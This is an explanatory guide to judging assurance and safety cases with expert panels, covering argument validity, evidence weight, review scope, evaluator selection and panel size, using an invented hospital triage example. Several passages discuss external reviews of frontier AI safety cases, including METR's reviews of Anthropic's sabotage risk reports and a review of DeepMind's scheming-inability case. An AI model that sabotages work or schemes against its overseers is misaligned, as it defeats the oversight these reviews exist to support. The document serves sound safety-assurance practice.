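# Using expert panels to judge assurance cases: choosing evaluators, avoiding conflicts of interest and running a questionnaire-based review

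## What an assurance case is and what a panel judges in it

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety. The UK nuclear industry adopted the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The method has since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI.

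Older safety rules mostly told engineers what to do. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of a British law that required at least two shafts or outlets for every mine seam. It was passed after a broken pump beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in 1862 and 204 miners suffocated. Such rules work well against accidents that have already happened but do much less for a new kind of system. With an assurance case, the developer (the organisation that built the system and, usually, wrote the case) chooses its own tests and analyses but has to explain why they are enough.

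Someone then has to judge the explanation. An inspector can count mine shafts, but a new argument needs people who can tell whether it works, and one way to find them is to appoint a panel. The panel's members, called evaluators, judge the case and had no part in writing it or building the system. A commissioning body, which may be the developer, a regulator or a third party, appoints the evaluators and receives their report. A facilitator runs the process but does not judge the case. The evaluators answer a questionnaire made up of items, each a question about one claim, one piece of evidence or one argument step. A round is one pass in which every evaluator answers the items, and later rounds follow feedback or discussion.

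### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim is the one the case is meant to establish, and supporting claims sit below it. An argument step is the inference from supporting claims, or from evidence, to the claim above them. Evidence is a record of something people observed or did, such as a test report or an inspection log. Most cases also contain assumptions, which the author states but deliberately does not support.

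An invented example shows how these fit together. A company wants to sell a hospital a triage assistant, a program that reads what arriving patients report and flags those who may need urgent help.

- **T**, the top claim: the triage assistant will not leave a patient with an emergency unattended.
- **S1**: in testing it flagged emergencies.
- **S2**: the test cases resemble those patients will bring.
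- **S3**: a nurse reviews every unflagged case within an hour.
- **W**: the argument step from S1, S2 and S3 to T.

The company cites a test report for S1, a comparison of the test cases with the hospital's past admissions for S2, and the nurses' rota for S3. It also assumes that patients can describe their symptoms.

Rushby calls a step like W, which infers a claim from other claims, a reasoning step. He calls the step from the test report to S1 an evidential step. He wants evaluators to use logic to decide whether a reasoning step works, and to use their judgment to weigh the evidence in an evidential step.

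Authors usually draw a case as a diagram, in one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its shapes: a rectangle for a claim (which GSN calls a goal), a circle for a reference to evidence, a parallelogram for a description of the reasoning, and an oval marked "A" for an assumption. In GSN, the triage case would have T in a rectangle at the top, W in a parallelogram beneath it, and three rectangles below that, each with a circle under it.

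Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, produces much the same tree as GSN, but with different shapes and the arrows reversed. More importantly, according to Rushby, CAE users put more into the written justification of each step, so the text at W could run to pages, while GSN users rely more on the structure to make the argument. An evaluator who gets a GSN diagram with one line of text at W should probably ask for more.

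Neither notation makes an argument any better. The SCSC standard is explicit that putting an argument into GSN does not establish its truth.

### Four questions that sound like one

The question "Is this a good case?" can mean at least four things, so two evaluators who interpret it differently will seem to disagree when they do not.

**Is the step valid?** A step is valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are true. To judge W, an evaluator supposes that S1, S2 and S3 are all true, even if she doubts them, and asks whether T could still be false. W is not valid as it stands, because the assistant might miss a patient who is having a heart attack and the nurse might not reach him for 55 minutes, which is consistent with S3. No claim in the case establishes that somebody comes when the assistant does raise a flag, either.

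Logicians call a step deductive if true premises guarantee the conclusion and inductive if they only make it likely. Many steps are inductive in current practice. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want authors to make every step deductive if they can, by adding whatever further claim, or "side condition", would close the gap. W would need at least two side conditions: that staff go to every flagged patient at once, and that no emergency the assistant misses becomes dangerous within an hour. The second is plainly false. The best argument for writing side conditions down is that nobody had to defend this one while it was hidden inside W. An author who cannot yet close a gap can insert a dummy claim, "something missing here", as a reminder.

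Rushby, who proposed this standard in 2015, said it remained to be seen whether real cases could meet it. Panels should expect many inductive steps, where the useful question is how much the premises support the conclusion and what could undermine that support.

A valid argument can also have false premises. An argument is sound if its steps are valid and its premises are true. Even if the company repaired W, its case would still be unsound because there is no nurse on Sundays.

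**Does the evidence support its claim?** Here the evaluator looks at the test report and at S1. Evidence that fits a claim may fit the opposite claim just as well, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask how far it discriminates between them. Write *c* for the claim and *e* for the evidence. P(*e* | *c*) is then the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure they recommend considering, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

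(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The measure is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance of a report this good if S1 is true and a 10% chance if S1 is false. The measure is then 0.8. If she then notices that the company tested last year's version of the assistant and has rewritten it since, she might decide that the report would look the same whether or not the new version flags emergencies. Both probabilities would then be 90%, so the measure would be zero and the report would not support S1. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually want people to put numbers on this. "Low", "medium" and "high" are enough, as long as the evaluator considers both probabilities.

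The exercise also exposes loose wording. An assistant that caught forty emergencies and missed ten did, in a sense, flag emergencies in testing. Bloomfield and Rushby find the same problem in the claim that a system "passed N tests", which is true of almost any system if you ignore its failures. They reword it as N successes in a row with no other failures. S1 needs similar rewording before anyone can say whether the report supports it.

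**Is something missing?** The questions about validity and evidence both start from what the author wrote down. Suppose the hospital tried the assistant on one ward for a month, but the case doesn't mention it. An evaluator could check every step and document in the case without learning of the trial. She would have to think of the possibility herself or already know that the trial happened. The same goes for patients who arrive unconscious, whom the company's assumptions exclude. This question overlaps somewhat with validity, since a missing premise can make a step invalid, but missing evidence can undermine a case even when every step is valid.

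A problem of any of these kinds is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Rushby compares defeaters to the hazards of a physical system and suggests looking for them in the same systematic, step-by-step way. Defeaters are also useful later for sorting a panel's objections.

**How confident is the evaluator overall?** Confidence is how strongly an evaluator believes a claim or step, given the evidence seen. It may not match the answers to the other questions. A nurse on the panel may find W invalid and still be fairly sure of T, because in her experience somebody walks through the waiting room every few minutes. She may well be right, but she is relying on a fact that is not in the case. If the questionnaire covers only her confidence in T, the developer won't learn that W is invalid.

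An evaluator's stated confidence is also only as useful as their calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated evaluator says "80%", they are right about eight times in ten. The facilitator can test calibration with seed questions, whose answers only the facilitator knows. Deriving confidence in T from confidence in S1, S2 and S3 is a separate, harder problem.

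### Why the experts cannot be argued away

Even a detailed assurance case needs expert opinion. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, points out that accepting an argument always involves judgement, however rigorous the argument is. Every supporting claim could have a further argument beneath it, without end, unless at some point a person accepts a statement without further argument. A case can change which statements people have to accept in this way. Strigini sees its purpose as largely to redirect dependence on judgement to issues where that judgement deserves trust, but he doubted that the cases of his day did this well.

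A senior doctor who is asked whether the triage assistant is safe may say yes, but nobody can check how she got from her experience to that answer, possibly not even the doctor herself. A narrower question is whether the test cases resemble the patients who come in on a Saturday night in January. Answering it still takes judgement, since "resemble" has no exact meaning here, but she can do it with the admissions records open in front of her, and a colleague who disagrees can point to the patients she forgot.

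Experts can still answer smaller questions inaccurately. Strigini notes that psychologists have documented many ways in which people, including trained people, misjudge uncertainty. He adds that some experts are routinely quite good, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Trusting a particular expert on a particular question therefore requires a separate argument that her experience is relevant and extensive enough, and that she has a record of being right in similar circumstances. Assurance cases seldom contain such an argument, and Strigini suspects that in many important applications it would not hold up. People also seem to do much better when they can count events than when they must reason in abstract probabilities, so "how many of the last hundred such patients would it have missed?" should work better than "what is the probability of a miss?"

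More mathematics helps up to a point. Strigini and his colleagues had experts spell out their reasoning as Bayesian belief networks, diagrams in which each link carries probabilities. Small networks helped people find mistakes in their own arguments, but people tended to build networks too complicated to check, and the results affected decisions even when everyone knew they were untrustworthy. This is one researcher's experience, and Strigini asked for empirical work on how often assurance cases prove accurate and which mistakes matter.

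### Why the authors should not be the judges

The people who built a system know it best, but when they judge its assurance case they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. Writing an assurance case encourages this bias, since the job is to assemble support for a conclusion chosen in advance. The company's engineers spent months on their test cases. When asked about S2, they will remember the care they took and not, as a night nurse would, the man who was too drunk to say where it hurt. Strigini observes that money adds to the bias, because an organisation that has paid for a lot of evidence wants it to count for something.

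Rushby thinks the most effective remedy is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. His main worry about custom-written cases is that they will not be examined this way, because often only the developer and the regulator read them. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that good outside reviewers are a defence, but add that they tend to come in late and only occasionally, so authors need to look for defeaters as they write. A case that gets neither kind of scrutiny becomes what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a case that exists to rubber-stamp a decision.

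This problem became pressing for AI developers in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Under the September guidelines, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, somebody from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. A colleague from another team is a better judge than the author, but still works for the company that wants to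 train the model.

Anthropic's risk reports similarly argue that the risk from its models is low. Under its current policy, the company publishes these reports every three to six months and commits only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so, thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

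Feakins and colleagues' deeper objection to AI safety cases is that much of the work on them concerns only the decision to deploy, so the argument is essentially that the developer looked for problems in a finished model and found none. In older industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. The group points out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that passing test flights is only one part of the argument.

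### Reviewing a case and assessing the risk

An outside panel can review the developer's case and judge whether the argument establishes its top claim, or it can set the case aside and make its own estimate of the risk. Commissioning bodies easily confuse these two jobs.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has both reviewed a developer's argument and run its own assessment. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible". In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy. Both times Anthropic set the claim and supplied the argument, and METR judged it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran its own pilot assessment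 of the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The difference between judging an argument and judging whether its conclusion is true is clearest when a review goes badly. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed that argument, then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still be very low.

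Likewise, a panel reviewing the hospital triage case can reject W in an afternoon, even though the assistant may be perfectly good. A team assessing the risk afresh would start with the patients and look for every way one of them could end up alone with an emergency, including ways the company hadn't thought of. It would probably also want to run its own tests, and all this would take far more time and access than reviewing the case. The hospital learns from the panel's review whether the company proved its point. If it also wants to know how often patients will go unattended, it has to request and pay for a separate assessment.

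## Setting the panel's question, materials and effort

The hospital has to choose between a review and a risk assessment before it approaches any evaluators, and it should put the choice in writing. If it wants a review of the company's case, it should ask the panel whether version 3 of the case establishes that release 2.1 of the triage assistant, in this emergency department and with the present nurses' rota, will not leave a patient with an emergency unattended, and whether it does so well enough for the hospital to switch the assistant on in March. This is better than asking "Is the triage assistant safe?" because each phrase settles a point the panel would otherwise argue about halfway through.

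AI developers have no standard form for this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes little consensus on the protocol or scope of an external evaluation, or on how to disclose and act on the results. A good short guide from older industries is *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), by the ISA (independent safety assurance) Working Group, a British group backed by four professional bodies in engineering and computing. It is written for professional assessors, but most of it also suits a panel.

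### What the brief should settle

The panel first needs to know what decision the case is meant to support, because that determines how good the case has to be. A case that would justify a one-week trial with a doctor watching every patient may not justify use on a night shift with two nurses. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed a published case for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in a deployment decision or meant it only as research, which the company could have settled in one sentence. They listed fourteen purposes it might have had, then held it to the standard of a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, some of their criticism is irrelevant.

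The brief must also specify which version of the case the panel will judge, since developers revise cases while people are reading them. The ISA Working Group applies the assessment only to the final version. Assessors may read drafts, but their comments on them only inform the final judgement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows why the version matters. METR received a draft on 11 February, sent Anthropic its comments on 25 February, received a revised report on 3 March and updated its review by the next day. It kept both reviews, each tied to a dated draft. The update dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, so applying the first review to the second draft would have been wrong on eight points. METR also committed to updating its review of the automated-research argument again if changes in Anthropic's final text affected its opinions.

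Scope is harder to get right. The hospital might reasonably leave out data protection, or patients who arrive by ambulance. But the company has already excluded unconscious patients by assumption, and an evaluator may think the danger is to those patients. Evaluators should only have to examine what is in scope, but they should be free to report a danger outside it.

Access covers documents, systems and people. For the 2026 review, METR had the unredacted report, a draft of an internal Anthropic team's own review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A panel will still have to take some facts on trust, and it helps to list them. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of such facts, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the capabilities under test. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure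 on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to compare the checklist with the accounts of employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published. A signed checklist is worth having, but the timetable needs time for a second round of questions about it.

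The 2025 review took about ten weeks and the 2026 one about three. Barrett and colleagues needed six people for roughly a day a week over three months, or about four person-months, to produce one round of comments. The ISA Working Group recommends setting firm dates for handing over documents, with allowance for delays and holidays. It also warns that bad news can arrive with very little time left to change the system or the case. If the hospital wants to switch the system on in March, a panel that reports in the last week of February is of little use.

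The brief should set out what happens after each possible verdict, including a "no". According to Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, a reviewer can agree with the applicant, disagree, or need more information. The hospital might decide that after a "no" the assistant stays off, the company may revise the case once, and the same panel rereads whatever changed. It might let the medical director overrule the panel, provided she publishes her reasons. If nobody has agreed on this beforehand, a "no" only starts a negotiation, and by then one side has already trained nurses and printed posters for the rollout.

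The brief should also specify who can block the report's publication. The ISA Working Group lets the client comment on a draft but not veto it or require changes. The 2026 review fell short of this standard because Anthropic could veto publication. In the end, METR only had to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the report had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

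### How much scrutiny a case needs

The ISA Working Group wants review effort to be in proportion to risk. The planner judges how likely the case is to contain errors that matter for safety and how much harm the system could do at worst. The greater the likelihood or the potential harm, the more rigorous the review should be.

Errors are more likely when the technology is new, the system or the argument is complicated, safety management is weak, or the developer has produced weak cases before. Reused parts also make errors more likely, because people may not understand how they behave. People make mistakes both when they are new to the work and when long experience has made them complacent. To judge the potential harm, the planner looks at past accidents with similar systems, how severe an accident could be, and whether safety depends on some action taking place. The triage assistant raises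 concerns about both error and harm because it is new, a missed heart attack can kill, and safety depends on a nurse coming to the patient.

This list deliberately leaves out the risk that the case itself claims. The Working Group imagines a case that contains major errors and concludes that a system's risk is very small when it is really very large. An assessor who believed the conclusion would plan a light review, which could easily miss the errors. The cases that understated risk the most would then get the least scrutiny. Nearly every case that reaches a panel concludes that the risk is acceptable, because that is what a case is for, so if the claimed risk set the effort, nearly every case would get a light review.

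Rigour depends partly on how many strands of the argument the evaluators examine (coverage) and how far they follow each one from the top-level argument towards the raw evidence (depth). An evaluator who reads only the one-line justifications for S1, S2 and S3 has full coverage but almost no depth, while one who spends the whole week on the test report behind S1 has great depth on that strand but little coverage. The Working Group thinks full coverage suits complex, novel or high-risk systems, while selective coverage is usually enough for low-risk systems or modest variants of established ones.

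How evaluators check the evidence also matters. They can consider whether a calculation looks plausible, or repeat it using a different method and test how much the answer changes with the inputs. They can skim test results, or examine how the company chose, ran and scored the tests.

Sometimes a panel can't review a case in the planned depth because the case doesn't give enough detail. For example, the company may report the share of emergencies caught but nothing about which ones were missed. The Working Group treats this as a weakness in the case, not a reason for less scrutiny. Panels will be tempted to consider the review finished because evaluators have nothing further to read.

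### Choosing what to read closely

Unlike the triage case, real assurance cases are too large to fit on one page. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) built a case for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The system removes the particle beams before they can damage the machine. Their case, which they call medium-sized, has 506 nodes (boxes in the diagram), including 146 claims, 70 pieces of evidence and 105 defeaters.

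Building the assurance case took about three months, 2,543 edits and 91.9 working days. Two junior engineers spent 28 days each and a senior engineer 31.4, including the time to learn how the system works. A second senior engineer spent 4.5 days on review, verification and validation. Viger and colleagues rightly call the cost negligible compared with the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. However, three of the four builders worked for a firm that specialises in assurance cases, and five more engineers checked the draft over two weeks, apparently without their time being included in the total.

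An evaluator who spent fifteen minutes on each claim, each piece of evidence and each of the 29 nodes that explain why a step works would need about 61 hours, or eight working days. Six evaluators would need 49 days between them, more than half the effort it took to build the case. Fifteen minutes is also too short to read a serious test report, so the panel has to choose what to review.

A panel can sensibly start by reviewing the whole case at shallow depth. Everyone reads the top claim and the first level or two beneath it, which in the CERN case means four branches, one for each main subsystem. The panel then asks the Working Group's two questions about each branch, how likely a mistake is and how bad it could be, and follows the branches that score high on both down to the evidence. In the triage case, those should probably include S3, the nurse's hourly check. S3 is the only protection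 for a patient the assistant misses, even though it looks like the least interesting part of the argument. The evidence for it is a rota, which shows only when nurses are supposed to check, so an evaluator should ask for the records of when they did.

The developer should know where the weak points are. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence proved wrong. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking the developer which parts it considers weakest, ideally after the reviewers have made their own list, so that the developer's answer does not steer them.

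A branch-by-branch review can miss dangers that run across several branches. Gao and colleagues, working with an expert assessor, suggest that assessors write their own small cases, each about one concern. In their example, the claim was that no credible failure in the equipment sending signals to a nuclear reactor's protection system would make the system miss an emergency shutdown. An applicant would be unlikely to organise a submission around that claim, but an assessor can use it to check whether the separate parts of the submission fit together. A hospital panel could do the same with the claim "the assistant's patients stay safe when the network goes down", which involves the flags, the nurse's list and possibly the phones.

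The remaining branches are worth sampling at random. If 7 of the 70 pieces of evidence in a case like CERN's were defective, an evaluator who opened 10 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one defective piece. If only one piece were defective, her chance would be one in seven. Sampling is decent at catching general sloppiness but poor at catching a single fatal error, so the branches where an error could kill somebody should not depend on it.

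The panel will want to revise its initial selection as the review proceeds. The ISA Working Group expects this, because if one piece of evidence turns out to be unexpectedly weak, the evidence meant to back it up needs a much closer look. The facilitator should therefore keep some of the evaluators' days in reserve.

### The documents a case leaves out

A case refers to a great deal that it does not contain. Drawing on practice in older safety-critical industries, Barrett and colleagues list what a developer should hand over with it. For most panels the essentials are these:

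- A description of the system and its boundary. Is the nurse who checks unflagged patients part of the triage system, or part of its surroundings?
- A description of the operating setting: who uses the system, for which tasks, with what access and under whose supervision. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
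- A hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, with causes, consequences and severity, and gives some reason to think the list is complete.
- Criteria for acceptable risk. How many missed emergencies a year would the hospital tolerate, and how does that compare with the nurses' record without the assistant?
- A record of which test checks which safety requirement, and an estimate of the risk that remains.
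- The conditions under which the case expires, such as a new release or a change in who uses it.

Developers will have withheld some of this, or never produced it. If a document is withheld because it is confidential, Barrett and colleagues want the developer to acknowledge that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. Otherwise, the panel can reject the case early and ask for what is missing, or reconstruct the material itself.

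Barrett and colleagues filled in missing parts of the case themselves. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also worked out their own routes to harm and their own model of the system. This took some of their four person-months. They write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, then requested the missing analysis.

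Early rejection is cheaper, and it leaves the work with the people who know the system. It should be the default when the system description, operating setting or risk criteria are missing, because a panel that invents these would be judging an imagined system against criteria nobody agreed to. But it is worth having the panel do a modest hazard analysis of its own, before it reads the developer's, even if the developer's is complete. Reviewers who work out the hazards themselves understand the system better and may find some that the developer missed.

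### What practitioners do

Few people who work on assurance cases use elaborate methods to decide whether to believe them. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024; journal publication 2025) interviewed 19 people who had contributed to real cases. The most common methods were peer review, arguing over defeaters, and comparing the case with a checklist. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They said the barriers to assessing confidence were the extra work, inadequate guidance, the subjectivity and interpretation of the results, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted.

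Nineteen interviews can show what some practitioners do and like, which is useful for planning, but not whether those practices catch errors. A panel that reads, objects and fills in a questionnaire is close to what these people already do, so evaluators will probably accept it, though they might well resist having to give a probability for every node. The budget has to cover the extra work as paid days. To address the lack of guidance, Barrett and colleagues suggest a workshop in which a new team practises on a small case that another team has already reviewed, then compares the results.

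## Choosing the evaluators: expertise, number and mix

The hospital should draft the questionnaire items before it chooses evaluators, because the items determine who can judge them. If it starts with names, it may well end up with three professors of emergency medicine and nobody who has worked an understaffed night shift. The ISA Working Group asks for competence in the system, in the setting where people will use it, and in the arguments and evidence that an assurance case usually contains. It also asks planners to explain how they will fill any gaps, including foreseeable ones such as a retirement or maternity leave. Probably no one person meets that standard for the triage assistant, but a panel can meet it jointly.

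### The expertise grid

Elicitation is the practice of getting experts to state what they know in a form other people can use. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), from the European Union's food safety agency, has organisers draw up a "profile matrix" before they contact anyone. Its rows are kinds of knowledge, each marked essential or desirable, and its columns are the sorts of people who might have them. An empty cell tells the organisers where to search. For an assurance case, the rows can be the items and the columns can be actual candidates:

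1. Beside each item, write down what a person has to know to answer it.
2. For each candidate, enter "yes" if she could check the evidence herself, "partly" if she could only follow the discussion and ask good questions, and nothing otherwise.
3. Recruit until every row has at least two people marked "yes".

Evaluating the triage case requires knowledge of emergency medicine, nursing workflow, test statistics and safety arguments. Suppose the hospital first approaches one person for each area, as shown in the first four columns below.

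| Item | Emergency doctor | Night nurse | Medical statistician | Rail safety assessor | Doctor who studies diagnostic tests | Nurse who assesses hospital software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does T follow from S1, S2 and S3? | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| Does the test report support S1? | partly | | yes | partly | yes | |
| Do the test cases resemble the patients (S2)? | yes | yes | partly | | yes | partly |
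| Does a nurse review every unflagged case within an hour (S3)? | partly | yes | | | | yes |
| Can a missed emergency become dangerous within an hour? | yes | partly | | | yes | partly |

With those four people, only S2 has two competent judges. The last two candidates fill all four remaining gaps because each has worked in two fields, so it is worth searching longer to find people like them.

A panel needs at least two evaluators. If a competent evaluator has a 60% chance of noticing a particular flaw, one evaluator will miss it 40% of the time, but two working independently will both miss it only 16% of the time. A single evaluator's answers are also hard to check, because nobody else on the panel can spot the ones that are confident but wrong. S3 should have three or four evaluators, since so much of the case depends on the nurse's check.

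EFSA distinguishes specific from comparable knowledge, and a commissioning body should record which kind each "yes" is based on. The rail assessor has never seen a triage system, but she has comparable knowledge because she has seen many arguments that rely on a tired person doing a routine check. EFSA also wants expertise at the right level of detail. To estimate the risk an insect poses to a crop, it would prefer someone who has studied several threats to that crop, ideally with local knowledge, over a general entomologist. By the same reasoning, a nurse who has worked nights in a similar department is a better judge of S3 than a professor of nursing.

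Some people know things the panel needs but should not judge the case. In EFSA's worked example about bacteria in imported food, an importer joins the discussion to explain how the food is transported but need not give estimates, because he may never have measured the bacteria. Similarly, the hospital's rota manager could explain what happens when a nurse calls in sick at 9 p.m. and then leave the evaluators to answer the item.

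### Three skills that people learn in different jobs

Knowing the subject, knowing how safety arguments fail and stating uncertainty accurately are separate skills. An emergency doctor uses subject knowledge to recognise a heart attack in a patient who insists that it is indigestion. People learn how safety arguments fail mostly by seeing many of them fail. An experienced assessor, for example, will ask whether an empty incident log means that there were no incidents or that nobody filled it in. An evaluator can know the subject and spot the bad argument, and still say "95%" when she should say "70%".

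Few people have all three skills, because each takes practice and feedback that the other two do not provide. EFSA argues that people can learn to make a judgement well only if they get regular, rapid and reliable feedback on it. Short-range weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, and some studies have found them well calibrated. Life insurance underwriters wait years for claims and never learn what happened to the applicants they turned down. Researchers found their risk estimates about as biased as those of students with no underwriting experience. Serious accidents are rare, so a safety assessor may never learn which of the cases she approved were wrong.

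Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, add the ability to adapt what one knows to new circumstances. This ability matters a lot for new technology, and long experience does not guarantee it. EFSA notes that after a big change in a field, someone with many years of experience from before the change may be less useful than someone with fewer years of experience, mostly gained since.

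EFSA treats knowledge of the subject as essential but skill with probabilities as only desirable, because training can supply that skill. Expertise in safety arguments can likewise be desirable rather than essential for most members of a panel, as long as two or more already know how such arguments fail. Subject knowledge remains essential because an afternoon's training cannot supply it.

### Does reputation predict accuracy?

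Commissioning bodies like eminent evaluators, partly because an eminent panel is easier to defend to a hospital board. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether highly regarded experts are also more accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts from fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each, and privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they and each of the others would do on test questions. They then answered five to ten questions about quantities whose true values the researchers knew. Most discussed their answers before giving a second, final set.

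The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. The correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings was 0.85, where a correlation measures how closely two things go together, from −1 to 1. But peer ratings predicted error poorly. Across the workshops, the correlation between a person's peer rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that highly rated people tended to be closer to the truth. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

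Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status cannot identify the accurate people, which is a little stronger than their numbers support. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, and the average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18 in both rounds. In groups of 13 to 25 people, a relationship this weak would rarely be statistically significant even if it were real. Reputation may therefore help slightly, but a correlation of that size would explain only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The group's average after discussion was a better choice than the judgment of its most highly regarded member. It was about as accurate or more accurate in every workshop but one, where that member was slightly more accurate.

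The later study by Hemming and colleagues had mostly similar results. Seventy-six participants predicted 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish, and the researchers could later check 13 of them. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants who had published at least once were better calibrated, by about one question in 13, but further publications made no difference. Peers had nominated 13 participants as experts and six as novices, but the two groups' scores overlapped too much to separate them. Some of the most accurate participants had not been nominated as either.

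Both studies tested numerical estimates about the natural world, so their findings may not apply to a question like whether W is valid. Peer review is a little closer to a panel's work, because reviewers also judge whether evidence supports a claim. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes mixed results on whether people with conventional credentials have better judgement. It also cites evidence that groups of laypeople can, under the right conditions, accurately predict which research claims will replicate.

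Experience is still useful, even though rank predicts little about how accurately people who already know the field will judge. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. The kind of experience can matter too. EFSA describes an exercise on dam failures in which engineers generally outperformed academics on seed questions, perhaps because they had more practical experience.

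EFSA considers training, relevant work and published output reasonable signs of expertise for filling in the grid. It considers job title, confidence, talkativeness, media presence and the employer's reputation unreliable. It also recommends asking candidates whether they find out how accurate their judgements were, and how soon. The hospital should ask every candidate this, because a nurse who audits missed emergencies each month has had a chance to learn from her mistakes that a consultant with a longer CV may not have had.

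Some studies instead use a score to show that their panels are qualified. *Construction of individualised care programmes for patients with pancreatic cancer*, which used several rounds of expert questionnaires, reports an "authority coefficient" of 0.918, where 0.7 or more counts as good. The coefficient is the average of two numbers, one for the basis of the expert's judgement and one for how familiar she says she is with the subject. An expert scores 0.5 for basis even if she gives the lowest rating to her practical experience, theoretical analysis, reading and intuition. If she also says she is "very familiar" with the subject, she scores 1.0 for familiarity, and her coefficient of 0.75 counts as good. Commissioning bodies should not use this score as evidence that a panel is accurate.

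### How many evaluators

EFSA recommends at least five experts. It also quotes Willy Aspinall, who had experience of more than 20 panels and thought 8 to 15 experts workable, since more would add expense without changing the findings much. Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups, which had five to nine members each after withdrawals. They also found little gain from larger numbers, as averaging all 58 remaining participants gave results no better than those of a typical small group.

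The gain from each extra judge falls quickly because judges make some of the same mistakes. Suppose *n* evaluators each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/*n*, which keeps shrinking as people join, but if ρ is above zero, the variance never falls below ρσ².

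Suppose six emergency doctors estimate the percentage of emergencies the assistant will miss, and each is typically off by 10 percentage points, so σ² is 100. If their errors were unrelated, their average would typically be off by about 4 points. But they have similar training and patients, so suppose ρ is 0.5. The variance of their average is then (100/6) × 3.5, or about 58, and the average is typically off by 7.6 points. Two evaluators with unrelated errors would have a smaller typical error. Adding six more doctors like them would reduce the typical error only to 7.4 points, whereas six evaluators with a ρ of 0.1 would reduce it to 5.

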